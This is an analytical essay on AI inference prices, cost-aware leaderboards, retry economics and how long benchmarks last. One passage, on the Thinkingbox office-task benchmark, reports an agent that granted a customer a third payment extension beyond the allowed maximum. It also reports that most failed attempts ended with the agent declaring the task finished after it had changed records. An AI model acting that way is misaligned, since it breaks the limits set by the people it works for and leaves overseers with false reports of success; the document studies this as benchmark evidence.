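Prices can fall because chips get cheaper, models become more efficient or profits shrink. To separate these causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Prices for open-weight models on the frontier fell about 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on AIME.

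The researchers then assumed that hardware gets 30% cheaper every year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, and the result for AIME is nearly the same. They attribute this remaining threefold yearly improvement to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and distillation. The hardware estimate comes from an Epoch AI page, but in the page's title the 30% is a gain in performance per dollar. That would be a factor of 1.3 and leave 3.5 for algorithms, which makes little difference.

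Dividing the price fall for all frontier models by the fall for open-weight ones gives an estimate of the effect of competition. The result is 5.3/4.6, or about 1.15, on GPQA Diamond and 11.7/4.7, or about 2.5, on AIME. Profit margins don't depend on which benchmark is used, so the two figures should be about the same. The gap suggests that the estimate is mostly noise, or that closed models improved at mathematics for reasons unrelated to margins. The most direct evidence for competition is a sudden drop in the price of closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond. Open-weight models in the same range had no such drop.

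The split matters for future prices because companies can cut their margins only to zero. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms, which together account for most of the estimated fall, have no such obvious limit.

### New records cost more

Gundlach and colleagues also calculated that the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 every year, even though tokens got cheaper. In their example, if the price of a given amount of computation falls tenfold but the next percentage point takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

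Few models set records, so the researchers' sample is small, with seven models for GPQA Diamond and five for each of the other benchmarks. This probably explains why the range is so wide.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that running Artificial Analysis's full index cost $2,486 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53, and $547 for the open-weight GLM-5, which scored 50. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore scored three points higher at about 4.5 times the cost. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than both for $892. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that by the summer the leading models differed more in cost than in ability. The average cost per task was $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, $2.03 for Claude Opus 5 and $1.54 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

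On ARC-AGI-1, the price of the best score has fallen. The record cost $4,560 per task in December 2024, $11.64 a year later and $0.52 two months after that. Ten of the releases that ARC Prize had listed by 22 November 2026 scored 98.5%, so spending more can barely improve the result. Developers now spend heavily on longer tasks, such as ARC-AGI-3 games, which cost more than $300 each to run with GPT-6 Astra.

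Benchmarking as a whole has not become cheaper either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the average cost of running a model on SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same, but some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. Few university groups can afford many runs at that price. Much of the testing has moved to private companies like Artificial Analysis, which publish only some of their cost data.

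### How much of the progress is spending?

If the best models cost more every year, some of their progress may come from the extra spending. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with two more regressions on GPQA Diamond. One predicts the logit of a model's score from the date alone, and the other uses both the date and the logarithm of the price.

For frontier models, the regression on date alone gives a gain of 1.30 logits a year. Including price reduces the gain to 0.68. A model that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. The claim that roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA is associated with higher spending is based on this difference. In the regression that includes price, a tenfold higher price is associated with a gain of 0.57 logits. The difference of 0.62 logits a year between the two rates therefore corresponds to a price increase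 of 10^(0.62/0.57), or about 12-fold a year, which is within the range for record-setting models.

The result depends a lot on the choice of models.

| GPQA Diamond sample | Prices in sample | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at constant price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| Record-setting models | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adjusting for price does not change the gain for the record-setting models. With only seven of them, this is weak evidence that spending played no part, but it counts against the claim that half of their gain came from higher spending. The researchers also describe the record-setters' gain of 1.00 as 48% higher than the frontier models' price-adjusted gain of 0.68. This means the price-adjusted gain is about a third lower than the record-setters' gain, not half. On the other two benchmarks, the same comparison gives differences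 of only 12% and 14%.

Even a stable result would not show that spending caused the improvement. The regression mostly compares different models, and an expensive model may be larger, newer or better trained than a cheap one, so running the cheap model for longer might not close the gap. Companies can also charge more for a model because it scores well. The higher price then results from progress, and controlling for it removes some of the progress the researchers wanted to measure.

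There is also a bias in the other direction, because a dollar buys more computation every year as hardware improves. Progress at a constant price therefore includes some growth in computation, and progress with a constant amount of computation would be slower than 0.68. Isolating the effect of spending would require running each new generation of models at several budgets. ARC Prize has started to collect such data by testing models at several levels of reasoning effort.

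### Will high inference costs last?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord thinks these costs are a serious obstacle. He has argued in a series of essays that much of the recent progress comes from letting models reason for longer. Training costs a fixed sum that a company can spread over all its users, whereas longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. A company can increase its spending per answer a hundredfold once, perhaps twice, but soon few customers will pay. If most gains come this way, progress should slow.

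Researchers at Epoch AI expect the high cost to be mostly temporary. An ability may be expensive when it first appears, but developers soon achieve it with smaller models or less reasoning. Their price study shows how quickly this has happened.

The ARC-AGI-1 prices support Epoch AI's side, subject to the reservations about training. So does the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a $0.10 model could match the AIME performance of a $1.00 model from about three months earlier. GPQA Diamond fits Ord's account better, because the best score available below a fixed price had levelled off by late 2025 while the overall record kept rising. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and coding without directly raising the cost of each answer. Ord would presumably reply that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning.

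The two positions are more compatible than they look. Suppose the record costs $1 per task this year, each new yearly record costs ten times as much as the last, and the price of any given score falls tenfold a year. Someone with $1 to spend per task can afford this year's record now. Next year's record will cost $10 when it appears and fall to $1 two years from now. The record after that will cost $100 when it appears and fall to $1 four years from now. The price of any given score falls quickly, as Epoch AI says, but the best score available on a fixed budget rises only half as fast as the record.

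More generally, if record prices rise by a factor r each year and the price of a given score falls by a factor f, the fixed budget keeps up with a fraction

log f / (log f + log r)

of the record's progress. With a tenfold fall and a threefold rise, that is 68%. With a fivefold fall and an 18-fold rise, it is 36%. Both rates come from the period up to November 2025, and the rise is the less certain of the two. If developers stop increasing what they spend per answer, r drops to 1 and the fraction goes to 100%, but the record itself would then have to improve without the extra spending. How much it would slow down is the part of the disagreement that price data can't settle.

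## How a spending limit changes a ranking

The best system for someone with $1 to spend per task may not be the best for someone with $1,000, so a leaderboard that ranks systems by accuracy alone is little help to either. Until 2024, leaderboards usually ranked AI agents this way. Agents are systems that work on a task over many steps and often use software tools.

### Elaborate agents and simple retries

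*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) measured the cost of running three well-known agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. All three run the model's program on the example tests included with each problem. If the program fails, LDB debugs it step by step, LATS searches through alternative programs, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

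The researchers compared these agents with much simpler methods. "Retry" asks GPT-4 again, up to five times, until a program passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but makes the model's output more random as the attempts go on. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
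|---|---|---|
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

Warming matched the best agent's score at less than half the cost. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored slightly lower than GPT-4 answering each problem once. Warming retries a problem only when the previous answer fails, so allowing up to five attempts costs 27% more than allowing one.

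Kapoor and colleagues knew of no earlier paper that had compared its agent with these three baselines on HumanEval. Researchers may therefore have credited planning and reflection with gains that came from trying again. HumanEval leaves little room for improvement, though. GPT-4 already solved 90% of its problems on the first attempt, and warming added only about six more. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that elaborate methods might still help on harder programming tasks.

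### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

ARC Prize began requiring costs to be reported in December 2024, after the o3-preview test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reported costs for nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Its software records every token the agents use and runs them on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts a test from weeks to hours. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each on average.

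The most expensive model run on a benchmark was on the cost-performance frontier in only one of nine cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which costs less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, was on it in seven.

Both studies use a stricter frontier than the usual one, comparing each system with mixes of two systems as well as with single systems, because a buyer can split problems between two. On HumanEval, one GPT-4 attempt costs $1.93 and is 89.6% accurate, and no single method beats it on both measures. But sending about three quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation costs the same and has an expected accuracy of 91.2%, so a single GPT-4 attempt is off the stricter frontier.

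The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also compared low and high reasoning effort in 36 combinations of model, agent and benchmark. More effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The abstract's phrase "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs" overstates this, because the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, high effort meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, whereas o3-preview had used about 56,000 tokens per sample. The result is good evidence that a small increase in reasoning often doesn't help agents, but weak evidence about large increases.

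A spending limit can keep a model off a leaderboard. The researchers didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, because they estimated it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire study.

### What a limit can apply to

On FrontierMath Erdős, another benchmark in Epoch AI's FrontierMath series, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within a limit of $300 or 72 hours each. Over all its attempts, which cost more than $220,000, it solved five. The two counts measure different things, as do scores under the other limits that testers use.

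| Limit on | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Money or tokens per task | $4 per task for SWE-Agent, a coding agent | Can the system do this job for less than the job is worth? |
| Money per run | $10,000 for ARC Prize's public leaderboard | How much of a batch of work can it do for a fixed sum? |
| Time | 72 hours per problem on FrontierMath Erdős | Will the answer arrive before a deadline? |
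| Hardware | Four graphics cards in the ARC-AGI-2 Kaggle contest | Which method makes the best use of these machines? |

A limit per task and a limit per run can give different results even when they allow the same average spending per task. Suppose a system can solve 80 of 100 tasks for $1 each and the other 20 for $40 each. With a limit of $10 per task, it solves 80. With a limit of $1,000 for the whole run, it can solve all 100 for $880, because the money left over from the easy tasks pays for the hard ones. A run limit therefore favors a system that divides its spending well among tasks over one that gets stuck early and runs out of money before trying the later tasks.

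Time limits favour systems that work in parallel. The larger o3-preview run used about 170 times as much computation as the smaller one but took only 11 times as long per task. A spending limit would have excluded the larger run, but a time limit alone would have had little effect. Time is also hard to measure fairly. Kapoor and colleagues warned that their timings might not reflect ordinary use, because running many agents at once can trigger providers' rate limits.

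With fixed hardware, price changes don't affect the result, and neither do the discounts a large company can get. But entrants can't use commercial models that run only on their provider's machines.

### Retries with and without a checker

Retrying helps only if there is a way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Tests can check a program, but there is usually no such test for an essay or a business decision.

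Suppose an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts. With a perfect checker, the system stops at its first success, and each success costs C/p on average, as in Erol and colleagues' cost-of-pass. A limit of k attempts doesn't change this average. The system then solves the task with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and makes [1 − (1 − p)^k] / p attempts on average, so dividing the expected cost by the probability of success still gives C/p. With more retries, the system therefore solves more tasks at the same average cost per success.

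Without a checker, the buyer pays for k attempts and has to pick one blindly. The chance that it is right is still p, so a success costs kC/p. Here are the results for C = $1 and p = 20%.

| Attempts allowed | Solved with a checker | Average spending with a checker | Cost per success with a checker | Cost per success without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $1.00 | $5 | $5 |
| 5 | 67% | $3.36 | $5 | $25 |
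| 20 | 99% | $4.94 | $5 | $100 |

Voting can do better than a blind pick, but only when the right answer is also the most common one.

Real checkers make mistakes. If this checker accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones, then 28% of attempts pass, and only 71% of the accepted attempts are right. More retries can't raise accuracy above 71%, because the system stops as soon as the checker accepts an answer. Similarly, a program can pass HumanEval's example tests and still fail the hidden tests that determine the score.

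Failed attempts can also be harder to detect and retry when an agent changes records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 office tasks such as refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. In one failed attempt, an agent saw that a customer had already had two payment extensions in the past year, the maximum allowed, and granted a third. Every step that changed a record ran without an error. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended cleanly after the agent had changed something, so an agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that it succeeded. Thinkingbox resets the database before each attempt, but in a real office somebody would have to undo the third extension before trying again.

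### One success or twenty

Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. They ranked the models by cost per successful attempt and by total cost per task solved in all 20 attempts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Success rate | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Cost per success | Cost per task solved 20 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | $0.127 (1st) | $9.76 (3rd) |
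| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | $0.131 (2nd) | $6.80 (1st) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | $0.242 (6th) | $20.68 (7th) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | $0.291 (8th) | $7.45 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | $0.475 (12th) | $13.30 (4th) |

Astra rises from eighth to second because it succeeds repeatedly on the same tasks. The second measure suits a company that wants to hand over a type of work without supervising it. The measure includes the cost of all 20 trials on all 507 tasks, so it is not the price of completing a future task. Twenty successes don't guarantee reliability, since a model that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row.

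Astra's second place also depends on its price. Li and colleagues used the cheapest eligible offer on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, on 20 September 2026. For Astra this was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, half the prices listed on Willison's weblog. If all its rates doubled, Astra would cost $14.90 per task solved every time and drop to fourth.

The cost of checking can also change the ranking. If a person charges V to check each attempt, the cost per success becomes (C + V)/p. At $5 per check, a success costs $7.78 with GPT-5.4, $7.99 with Opus 5 and $8.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol. When checking is free, Opus 5 costs almost four times as much per success as Sol, but it becomes cheaper than Sol once a check costs more than about $3.

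### The same models at three budgets

The table gives the Thinkingbox ranking at three budgets per attempt. Each row lists the best models whose average cost per attempt, calculated by dividing the model's total cost by its 10,140 attempts, is no more than the budget.

| Budget per attempt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.9% | Kimi K2.6, 37.7% | Grok 4.3, 14.4% |
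| $0.15 | GPT-5.4, 65.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.9% | Kimi K3, 57.4% |
| $0.35 | Claude Opus 5, 66.5% | GPT-5.4, 65.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 61.9% |

A different model ranks first at each budget, but only GPT-5.6 Sol has a clear lead, of 24 points at 8 cents. At 35 cents, Opus 5 is about one point ahead of GPT-5.4, well within the margin of error, and costs nearly four times as much per attempt. These costs are averages, so a strict limit would cut off some unusually long attempts and could lower the scores.

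The ranking would change again if each model had 20 attempts per task and a perfect checker to identify correct answers. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, for at most $2.77 per task on average, and GPT-5.4 solved 91.1% for at most $1.72. Opus 5 falls from first place to ninth, with 79.1% for at most $6.32. It solved 241 tasks on every attempt and 106 on none, so retries could make a difference on only the other 160. Retries could make a difference for Kimi K3 on 408 tasks.

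A more expensive model can also score lower. *EEGAgentBench* (Wu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,072 tasks about electrical recordings of the brain, such as finding seizures or labelling stages of sleep. Among the 19 models whose prices could be compared, Claude Opus 4.6 cost the most, about $2,397 for the whole benchmark, and scored 0.463 on a scale that combines accuracy and similar measures. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score, 0.631, for $724, and the open-weight MiniMax-M3 scored 0.530 for $94.

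The top model again depends on the budget. Among those models, MiniMax-M3 leads at $100 and GPT-5.6 Sol leads at $1,000. At $20, the best choice on the frontier is an older Baidu model that scores 0.402 for $15. However, Wu and colleagues priced all input at the full rate, without the usual discounts for resent text, so the actual costs may be lower and the gaps between models may be different.

### The case for scores without a limit

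A spending limit can exclude expensive results that are early signs of what models will soon do cheaply. For example, a leaderboard with a limit of $5 per task would have left out o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1.

Some buyers can also afford expensive answers now. Astra's five solutions on FrontierMath Erdős cost an average of at least $44,000 each, including failed attempts. That is little for a result that would otherwise take a research team a year. The same $300 also buys more computation as prices fall, so a rising score under a fixed limit reflects both better models and lower prices.

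The opposing argument is that spending more can raise a score without any new idea. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem and over 30% with a million. They conclude that even researchers with no interest in cost must control for it, because otherwise they can't tell a better design from a larger number of attempts. Expensive results are also hard to repeat. A single run of SWE-Agent on the full SWE-bench, which has over 2,000 tasks, could cost more than $8,000 even with the agent's limit of $4 per task. Few teams will pay for the several runs needed to estimate how much the score varies.

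These objections apply to ranking capped and uncapped scores together, not to publishing both. An uncapped score needs its cost listed beside it so readers can tell how far the price has to fall. For FrontierMath Erdős, the cost per solution would have to fall about 150-fold to go from $44,000 to $300. Costs on other benchmarks have fallen five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate the drop would take two to three years. Research mathematics may not follow the same trend, and users without a checker won't benefit from savings that depend on one.

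### What a result has to state

Kapoor and colleagues argue that dollars are the right unit for someone choosing a product but a poor one for scientific comparison, because prices change and large companies can run models more cheaply. They recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so that anyone can recalculate the cost later. The choice of unit affects which models look efficient. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but for one when they counted dollars. Tokens aren't neutral either, because a large model needs more computation for each one.

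For two results to be comparable, a reader needs to know:

- The exact model, its reasoning effort and its harness. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one browsing harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two points.
- How many attempts the system made, how it chose its final answer, and whether it used a checker that ordinary users wouldn't have.
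- What the limit applied to and how the testers scored tasks that reached it. For the released o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI-1, the scoring choice made the difference between 82% and about 30%.
- The number of input, cached and output tokens, including those from failed attempts, and the prices with their date. OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release, so an undated cost could be wrong by a factor of five.
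- How the tasks reached the system. NovelQA, a benchmark about novels, asks all its questions about a book at once, so a model that reads the whole book pays for it only once. Looking up relevant passages instead costs half as much on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when questions arrive one at a time.
- The number of tasks and runs, and the margin of error.

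## How long hard benchmarks have lasted

Hard benchmarks have lasted from five months to more than six years, and for many, the figure depends on what counts as the end. The table uses two end points: the first score that matched the human baseline, and the first score of at least 90%, which stands in for "near-ceiling". Both use the best published result, regardless of cost.

| Benchmark | Released | First score | Months to human baseline | Months to 90% |
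|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | 99.3% | about 170 | 0 |
| ImageNet (top-5) | 2010 | 71.8% | about 60 | at most 50 |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0% | 27 | at most 27 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 66.5% or 70.0% | 15 | more than 15 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5% | 20 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | about 20% | 61 (average person), 75 (two testers) | 73 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 39 | 39 |
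| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | 15 (PhD student), 42 (medallist) | 42 |
| GSM8K | October 2021 | about 33% | none measured | at most 17 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | October 2022 | 56.6% | 0 | at most 20 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 10 | at most 27 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 8% | not yet | not yet |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% | 9 to 11 | 16 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | about 5% | none measured | 14 |
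| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | below 1% | 5, or not yet | 5, or not yet |

"At most" marks benchmarks that a less publicised system may have solved earlier. For ARC-AGI-3, the five months applies to GPT-6 Astra with the Provider Adapter harness, and "not yet" applies to the Standard harness.

### Other thresholds, other orders

The two measures differ most for MNIST. The best network misread only 0.7% of the digits in 1998, so by the 90% rule the benchmark was solved on the day it was released. By the human baseline it lasted 14 years, longer than any other benchmark in the table. MATH and SuperGLUE also change order depending on the measure. A system beat the PhD student's score on MATH after 15 months, sooner than any system matched people on SuperGLUE. But systems took 42 months to reach 90% on MATH, more than twice as long as on SuperGLUE.

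Small changes to the threshold matter too. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 after 11 months, so lowering the threshold from 90% to 84% shortens the time that benchmark lasted by five months. On Humanity's Last Exam, 90% may be impossible, because the highest possible score is about 85% if every disputed answer is wrong. Even a threshold of nine tenths of that maximum, about 77%, is well above the 61.4% that Claude Opus 5.5 scored on the text questions after 20 months.

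In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) count a benchmark as solved once a model scores above 80%. They collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks and found that 27 had been solved. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks were therefore released before 2025. Even if all 27 solved ones were too, 10 out of 37, or 27%, were unsolved, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that models had passed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025.

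### Are lifetimes getting shorter?

Many researchers think benchmarks are being solved faster than they used to be. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues wrote in *Dynabench* (2021) that models used to take decades to pass the human score on a benchmark and now routinely did it within a few years. *Dynatask* (2022) puts the time at several years for MNIST, ImageNet and Switchboard, a test of transcribing phone conversations, and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE. In 2026, the host of Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* said most benchmarks last months, and really good ones a year or two.

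These descriptions exaggerate the contrast somewhat. Models took 14 years to reach the human baseline on MNIST and about five on ImageNet, not decades. They took 27 months on SQuAD 1.1 and 20 months on SuperGLUE. Elsewhere, Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which fits most of the table.

Comparisons like these also depend on which result is used as the starting point. Kiela and colleagues set each benchmark's initial performance at −1 and human performance at 0 so that they could plot very different benchmarks on one chart. LeCun's 1998 comparison on MNIST included a linear classifier with a 12% error rate and a network with 0.7%, against about 0.2% for people. The network is at −0.04, almost level with people, if the classifier is the starting point, but at −1 if the network itself is.

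Lifetimes in the table don't fall steadily with release date. SuperGLUE scores reached 90% in 20 months, while scores on MMLU and MATH, which came out later, took about 40. Scores on SWAG, the sentence-completion test from 2018, rose from 59% to 86% in two months. The latest three benchmarks to reach 90% took only 16, 14 and five months, partly because a recent benchmark has a lifetime to count only if it reached 90% quickly. One that came out in March 2025 and reached 90% by September 2026 can't have lasted more than 18 months. Humanity's Last Exam is lasting longer, so it isn't in the average yet.

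ARC-AGI-1, GPQA Diamond, ARC-AGI-2, FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 came out over more than six years, but models first scored 90% on each of them in the space of about a year, ending in September 2026. When better models solve several benchmarks at about the same time, the newest will have lasted the shortest time simply because it came out last. If ARC Prize had released ARC-AGI-3 in 2019, it might well have lasted almost seven years.

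The time scores take to rise from 50% to 90% is a better measure of pace, because it excludes the early period when scores stay low.

| Benchmark | First 50% | First 90% | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | September 2024 | 27 |
| GPQA Diamond | by June 2024 | by February 2026 | about 20 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | late 2024 | December 2025 | about 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | July 2025 | not yet | more than 14 |
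| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 was solved even faster than GPQA Diamond or ARC-AGI-1, with the best score rising from 31% in January 2026 to 97.6% eight months later. These figures suggest that scores now climb faster, at least on puzzles and mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, as progress on it has been roughly as fast as progress on MATH was in 2021 and 2022. Scores on the exam rose from about 8% to 61% in 20 months, while scores on MATH rose from about 7% to 50% in 15 months. Faulty questions may be holding the exam's scores down, and it also tests much obscure knowledge, which longer reasoning can't supply.

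### Why steady progress looks like a jump

ARC-AGI-1 lasted so long mainly because language models spent years near zero on it. A simple model of test scores shows how this can happen without any sudden change in ability. Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula as

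score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The curve is steep if the tasks are all about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can soon solve most of them. Scores rise slowly when the tasks range from easy to very hard.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150, and the best model starts at 120 and gains one point every month. This is close to the real pace. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which Epoch AI puts at about 13 index points. The table shows the scores for an illustrative slope of 0.2 and for a much shallower one.

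| Month | Capability | Score with slope 0.2 | Score with slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 0.2% | 8% |
| 12 | 132 | 3% | 19% |
| 18 | 138 | 8% | 28% |
| 24 | 144 | 23% | 38% |
| 30 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 36 | 156 | 77% | 62% |
| 42 | 162 | 92% | 72% |
| 54 | 174 | 99% | 87% |

Capability rises by the same amount every month, but the score on the steep benchmark rises 8 points in the first 18 months and 83 in the next 24. Anyone watching only that score would conclude that AI had been stuck and then had a breakthrough. On the shallow benchmark, the same progress raises the score steadily.

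Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. At one point a month, that would take roughly one year for ARC-AGI and three for WeirdML.

The ARC-AGI-1 record fits the curve fairly well. Epoch AI put GPT-4 at 125.7 on the index, o1-preview at 134.7 and the released o3 at 144.1. On ARC-AGI-1, these models scored close to zero, 18% and 53%. The score therefore rose about twice as much from o1-preview to o3 as from GPT-4 to o1-preview, for a similar gain on the index. But the first step took 18 months and the second took seven, so the curve explains only part of the jump, and the rest is faster progress on the index. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI also uses ARC-AGI scores to calculate the index.

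How steady progress looks depends partly on how capability is measured. The best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line over time, and Ho and colleagues didn't build that trend into their model, which leaves out release dates. But the size of a capability point depends on the assumed shape of the curve, and another shape would stretch the scale in some places and squeeze it in others. A single number also can't capture everything a model can do. Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

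### Harder benchmarks and wider ones

A launch score near zero is a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. With a slope of 0.2, a model has an expected score of 0.2% on a benchmark 30 points above its capability, and 0.03% on one 40 points above. It would usually get nothing right on 100 tasks from either, but if capability rose one point a month, the second benchmark would last ten months longer. ARC-AGI-3 had a lower launch score than Humanity's Last Exam and was solved much sooner, at least with the more generous harness. Ho and colleagues think their own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most of the scores they had came from the flat bottom of the curve, where the data hardly constrain the difficulty.

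Benchmark designers still aim for low initial scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and calls a benchmark dead if the top model already scores 80%. It also cites Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench, who wants questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

On the S-shaped curve, however, extra difficulty mostly delays the rise in scores. Raising the difficulty by 12 points postpones both the 10% score and the 90% score by a year. With a slope of 0.2, the period between them, when testers can best tell models apart, remains 22 months. Mixing easy and hard tasks lengthens that period, but it also brings the scores of two similar models closer together, since fewer of the tasks lie between what one can do and what the other can. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes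 a related effect as benchmarks age. Models master the easy tasks first, and those tasks then no longer help to separate the best models, although they still count towards the score.

### Three patterns in a thousand records

Hand-picked histories can't show how common these patterns are. Ott and colleagues looked for them across computer vision and language, using results up to mid-2022. They started with 3,765 benchmarks and kept only records with at least five successive best scores over at least a year. This left 1,079 records from 654 benchmarks, some of which have more than one measure. They then used a clustering program to sort the records by shape.

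| Pattern | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Plateau, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

All three could be parts of the same S-shaped curve. Scores on a benchmark that was much too hard for models when it came out would stay flat and then rise quickly, while scores on one that models could already mostly do would soon level off. But Ott and colleagues point out that a plateau may also occur because researchers lack a good enough method or have lost interest, and the shape of the curve alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

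The filter also removed benchmarks that one system solved in a single jump and benchmarks on which nobody beat the first result, because both kinds have too few best scores. About half of the original benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time. The shares therefore describe only the minority of benchmarks on which researchers kept improving the best score.

### The saturation index

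Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 language benchmarks. With s₁ as the best score, s₅ as the fifth best and n as the number of tasks, they calculate

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. They divide by the square root of n, rather than by n as in an ordinary standard error, so that a few very large tests don't dominate the results.

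Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 85%. On a test with 100 tasks, SE is 14.7 percentage points, R is 0.34 and the index is 0.89, so the benchmark counts as highly saturated. On a test with 10,000 tasks, SE is 4.7 points, R is 1.07 and the index is 0.32, so it counts as moderately saturated. The index is lower on the larger test because a five-point gap is less likely to be due to chance when there are more tasks. With the ordinary standard error, the gap on the larger test would be more than ten standard errors, so even an index of 0.32 understates how clearly that test separates the models.

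By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how the index is calculated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the top three models instead of the top five, only 48% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. When they used the ordinary n, only 18% did. The ranking of benchmarks barely changed, and most moves were to a neighbouring category, but some were larger. On MATH-500, the 500-problem subset of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. Its published index is 0.92, which is very high, but with the ordinary standard error it would be 0.14, which is low.

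The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tasks, has an index of 0.99, although the best models score about 79% on it. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have plenty of room for higher scores. In their slides, Akhtar and colleagues present ARC-AGI-1 as the example of stagnation that a new kind of model can end. Their paper lists ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. By November 2026, ten releases had tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which puts its index at exactly 1.

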